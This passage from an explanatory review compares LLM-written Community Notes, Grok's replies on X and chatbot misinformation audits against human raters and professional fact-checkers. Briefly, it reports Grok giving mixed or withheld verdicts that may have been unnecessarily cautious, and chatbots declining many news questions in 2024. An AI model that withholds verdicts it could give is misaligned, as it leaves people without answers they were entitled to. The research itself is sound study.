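Li and Bakker estimated that raters in the political centre rated human notes 0.785 on average and the LLM's notes 0.104 higher. When they sorted raters into three groups, the LLM's advantage was 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.095 on the left, but only 0.012 on the right. The LLM's notes had a higher share of helpful ratings in all three groups.

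The preference was also small when the same person rated an LLM note and a human note on the same post. The two notes got the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons. The LLM note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

### Why X displayed fewer of them

Despite the better ratings, X displayed a smaller share of the LLM's notes. The table compares outcomes on the platform with those from a second analysis that uses only "common raters", who had rated every note on a post.

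| Outcome | LLM notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Reached helpful status and display (%) | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| Reached not-helpful status (%) | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Common raters: average helpfulness score | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Common raters: would reach helpful status (%) | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Common raters: would reach not-helpful status (%) | 0.9 | 1.4 |

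A likely reason is that the LLM's notes came later. A person can write a note on noticing a post, but the program had to wait for other users to flag it. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes were older than the LLM's. Older notes have more time to collect ratings, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In a simplified form,

score = v × n / (n + λ)

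where v is the value the ratings alone would suggest, n is the number of ratings and λ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose v is 0.50 and λ is 5 (invented numbers). A note with 51 ratings then scores 0.46 and an equally good one with 22 ratings scores 0.41. If the cut-off lies between them, X displays only the first.

The common-rater analysis reduces this problem because the same people rated every note on a post. It leaves 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The LLM's notes had significantly higher scores, but the differences in status could be due to chance. The analysis supports the claim that raters slightly preferred the LLM's notes, but it doesn't show that X would have displayed more of them if they had arrived earlier. The order in which people read the notes is also unknown, and reading one note may affect how someone judges the next.

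Late notes are also less useful to readers, whatever their quality. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has taken place.

### Why a helpful note need not be accurate

Raters judge whether a note helps, and nobody compared these notes with verdicts from professional fact-checkers. The reasons raters selected suggest that sources and tone explain much of the LLM's advantage. On average, raters praised the sources in 58.2% of the favourable ratings of its notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes. In the less favourable ratings, they called the LLM's notes argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for human notes. But raters marked the two kinds of note as incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%), so these data don't show that the LLM made fewer factual errors.

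Raters also called the LLM's notes unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%). The LLM sometimes corrected jokes, satire or personal opinions as if they were factual claims. In laboratory tests, researchers choose claims that can be checked, so this error can rarely occur.

The LLM had its largest advantage on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers, who cited posts on X far more often than the LLM did. Some human writers also used AI as evidence, linking to Grok in 2.6% of human notes.

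Some independent evidence indicates that Community Notes can be accurate. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The study covers a single well-documented subject, and its figure doesn't carry over to a language model writing about breaking news.

AI writers have become common since then. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that their share of all helpful notes rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. Li and Bakker cite a report from May 2026 that eight AI bots were writing half of all Community Notes. Human raters still decide which notes X displays, as *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) points out. In the system described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), raters can also suggest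 changes. The program revises a note they find unhelpful and resubmits it for rating until it reaches a stable helpful status or two weeks have passed.

### What people ask Grok

X users can also get a verdict without waiting for anyone to agree on it. If they tag Grok, which is also X's built-in chatbot, in a reply to a post, it answers publicly in the same conversation. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months after X introduced the feature. They used a language model to sort the requests by purpose:

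| Purpose | Share of requests (%) |
|---|---|
| General information | 36.6 |
| Verifying a claim | 17.8 |
| Debate | 12.5 |
| Humour | 9.9 |
| Explaining or translating a post | 4.4 |

The rest included casual chat and requests for images. About 80% of requests were replies to existing posts, and 77% of the users asked Grok only once in the sample.

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, found a smaller share of verification requests. It covers English-language requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival chatbot on X, from February to September 2025. Requests for a fact check made up 7.6% of all interactions, or between 1.4 and 1.7 million requests, depending on the version of the paper. The two studies covered different languages and months and classified requests differently, so the lower share doesn't show that people lost interest.

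People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats.

The median reply from Grok in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views and no likes, so a single answer usually misleads or corrects few people. A displayed Community Note, by contrast, appears directly under the post.

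### Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compared Grok with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Even seven months later, 84.4% of these posts had no Community Note, 12.3% had at least one note but none on display, and only 3.3% had a displayed note.

Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds, down from 2.7 minutes in Bobek and colleagues' 2025 data. Where X eventually displayed a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. A note was visible before anyone had asked in only 55 of 968 cases.

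Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. By contrast, most claims are refuted in datasets built on journalists' work, such as AVeriTeC. Always answering "refuted" would be right on most AVeriTeC claims but, if Grok's verdicts are roughly right, wrong on about half of these posts. A system tuned on professional fact-checks may therefore reject too many claims in public use.

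Community Notes does little for people who doubt a true post. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X displayed none of them because its rules permit only notes that label a post misleading to appear. Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of verdicts from 39 organisations were "true".

Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, a working paper by Zhou and Hou used the three months before Grok's introduction to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months afterwards, note requests, active contributors, written notes and ratings all fell below that projection. Other changes at X could have contributed to the decline. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of questions to Grok about a post and the chance that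 the post received a helpful note, but a comparison between posts could miss a general loss of contributors.

### How often Grok agrees with professionals

Wack and Warren took Grok's verdicts as given, so their study doesn't measure how many were right. As a check, they had a Perplexity model with web search judge 600 of the queried claims. When it reached a decision, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But two chatbots can make the same mistake, especially if they find the same web pages.

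Renault, Mosleh and Rand made a more direct comparison by asking professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of posts and measuring how often the chatbots gave the same rating. In the first version of the study, with 100 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later version with 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

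On these posts, Grok 3 agreed with fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other. Its disagreements with them don't show that it was wrong on more than 40% of the posts, because fact-checkers also err. If they err independently and seldom make the same error, their 59.3% agreement with each other implies that each is right about 77% of the time (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.59). Even a perfect chatbot would then agree with each of them only about 77% of the time. The posts were evidently hard to rate, and the result applies to a 2025 model.

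The version of Grok available through its programming interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Its rate of agreement was not significantly different from the rate among the fact-checkers themselves. Laboratory studies usually use such an interface, so they may overestimate how well the public product performs.

A fact checker can also do badly on breaking news even when its average accuracy is good. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 war and found inaccurate and contradictory verifications by Grok. Evidence is scarcest in the first hours of an event, as Glockner and colleagues' argument implies, and Grok typically answers within minutes, before more evidence can appear.

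Grok sometimes withholds a clear verdict. In the 2026 data, it gave a mixed answer on 20.0% of the posts it answered and declined to judge 2.1%. In a sample of the mixed answers, Perplexity could resolve 167 claims and judged 100 of them accurate, so some of these answers may have been unnecessarily cautious.

### Audits of chatbots

Many people ask chatbots questions outside social media. Journalists and fact-checkers test these chatbots by asking each one the same questions and scoring the answers.

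In July 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, to test six chatbots with web access. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its own fact-checks. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. They put the 30 questions to the chatbots and compared the results with those of four search engines.

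One of the leading questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise. Across all questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

NPR asked three things about each answer:

- Did it begin by giving an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
- Did it analyse the premise or the sources accurately at any point?
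- Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer with three yeses was a debunk, one with three noes was a complete failure, and any other was "muddled". For instance, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't warn until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR didn't count muddled answers as debunks.

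To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a failure only when the results didn't challenge the story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often by this measure, although the test was easier for search engines in one respect, because one good link was enough to pass even if every link above it was false. The test didn't measure what people would have concluded after reading either kind of result.

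The AI summaries that some search engines place above their links did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them, though Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions.

When Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a story, it cited state-aligned sources more often than when it succeeded. This is consistent with the laboratory tests of planted evidence, but the sources may not have caused the errors. If few reliable outlets had covered a story, the chatbot would have had less evidence against it and been more likely to cite state-aligned pages.

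In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested several leading chatbots on more ordinary questions, asking the same 22 every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the contested ones.

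Chatbots erred by presenting old figures or policies as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases, the same question got materially different answers over time. If an audit includes each question only once, it will miss this inconsistency, and a chatbot's rating could depend on the day it was tested.

In August 2026 Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on the subject. So a published fact-check did not always correct the answers, even though it would normally give the retriever something to find.

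### Why the audits give different pictures

The choice of questions explains part of the contrast. Chatbots did well when Full Fact asked about subjects with official guidance and worse when it asked about fakes that had just begun to spread. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and did not represent normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as an overall error rate, but a fact checker has to deal with false stories even if few people ask about them.

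Scoring matters just as much. The table compares four audits by what they counted.

| Audit | Questions | What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news, 11 chatbots | false claims repeated | more than 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false stories from foreign states, 6 chatbots | answers that fully debunked the story | about 75% |
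| Full Fact benchmark | 22 factual and civic questions | accuracy, openness about sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility | mostly reliable, with recurring errors |
| Forum AI | news and election topics | answers with at least one factual error | about 30% |

The first row comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) and the last from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which reports on the company's own benchmark. Forum AI counted any wrong date, number or attribution as an error, while NPR looked only at the main point of the answer. The stricter rule can give a fairly accurate chatbot a high error rate. If an answer contains 12 factual statements and each has a 97% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%. Claude had the best sources in Forum AI's test, but 41% of its answers contained an error, compared with 9% of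 ChatGPT's.

The way an audit counts refusals can affect the trend it finds. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the share of answers with false information in NewsGuard's yearly audit rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. In 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, but in 2025 they answered every one. Part of the rise may come from chatbots answering questions they previously would have declined.

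The audits also used mostly English questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were still primarily in English, so good results in English may not hold in other languages.

### How readers respond to the verdicts

A fact checker's verdict helps or harms readers only if they believe it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested how ChatGPT's fact checks affected people's judgments of political headlines. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines correctly, but its fact checks did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly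 called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

The second effect complicates the case for abstention. "Not enough information" is the right verdict when evidence is missing, but a reader may take it as a sign that the claim could well be true. A system that abstains should therefore also explain what evidence it searched for and didn't find, although this experiment didn't test such an explanation.

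The model was an early one, and later results are more favourable. In an experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand with 1,592 Americans, fact checks by Grok and Perplexity made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks had in earlier studies. Telling participants which model had produced the verdict made their responses to Grok differ by political party, but did not change their responses to Perplexity.

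Readers don't generally seem to reject a fact check because they know AI was involved. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with a total of 3,978 participants. Fact checks labeled as AI-assisted still improved people's ability to tell true from false. An "AI-generated" label is therefore unlikely to make readers suspicious enough to protect them from a wrong verdict.

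### How professional fact-checkers use these tools

Some journalists use the public's questions to Grok but disregard its answers. Indicator, which covers online deception, built a public tracker of the posts that people most often ask Grok to verify. It shows how many requests each post has received, Grok's median reply and any Community Notes. In effect, the tracker performs the claim detection described at the start by measuring which claims people doubt. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* advises against trusting a single answer from Grok on fast-moving news or images of conflict, but calls a large number of requests a good sign that a post deserves a check.

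Fact-checkers also supply evidence to the chatbots. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines a year of Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a fact-checking organisation that covers Iran. During the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated images and videos, but in other cases it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. If chatbots and volunteer notes reduced fact-checkers' funding or readership, the chatbots could lose some of the evidence they depend on.

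Full Fact's five criteria suggest what professionals would require before relying on a chatbot. It should be accurate, cite good sources, admit uncertainty, recognise when its information may be out of date and answer the same question consistently. Grok falls well short on sources. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. A journalist who received an answer without a named source or link would have to repeat the search before publishing anything based on it.
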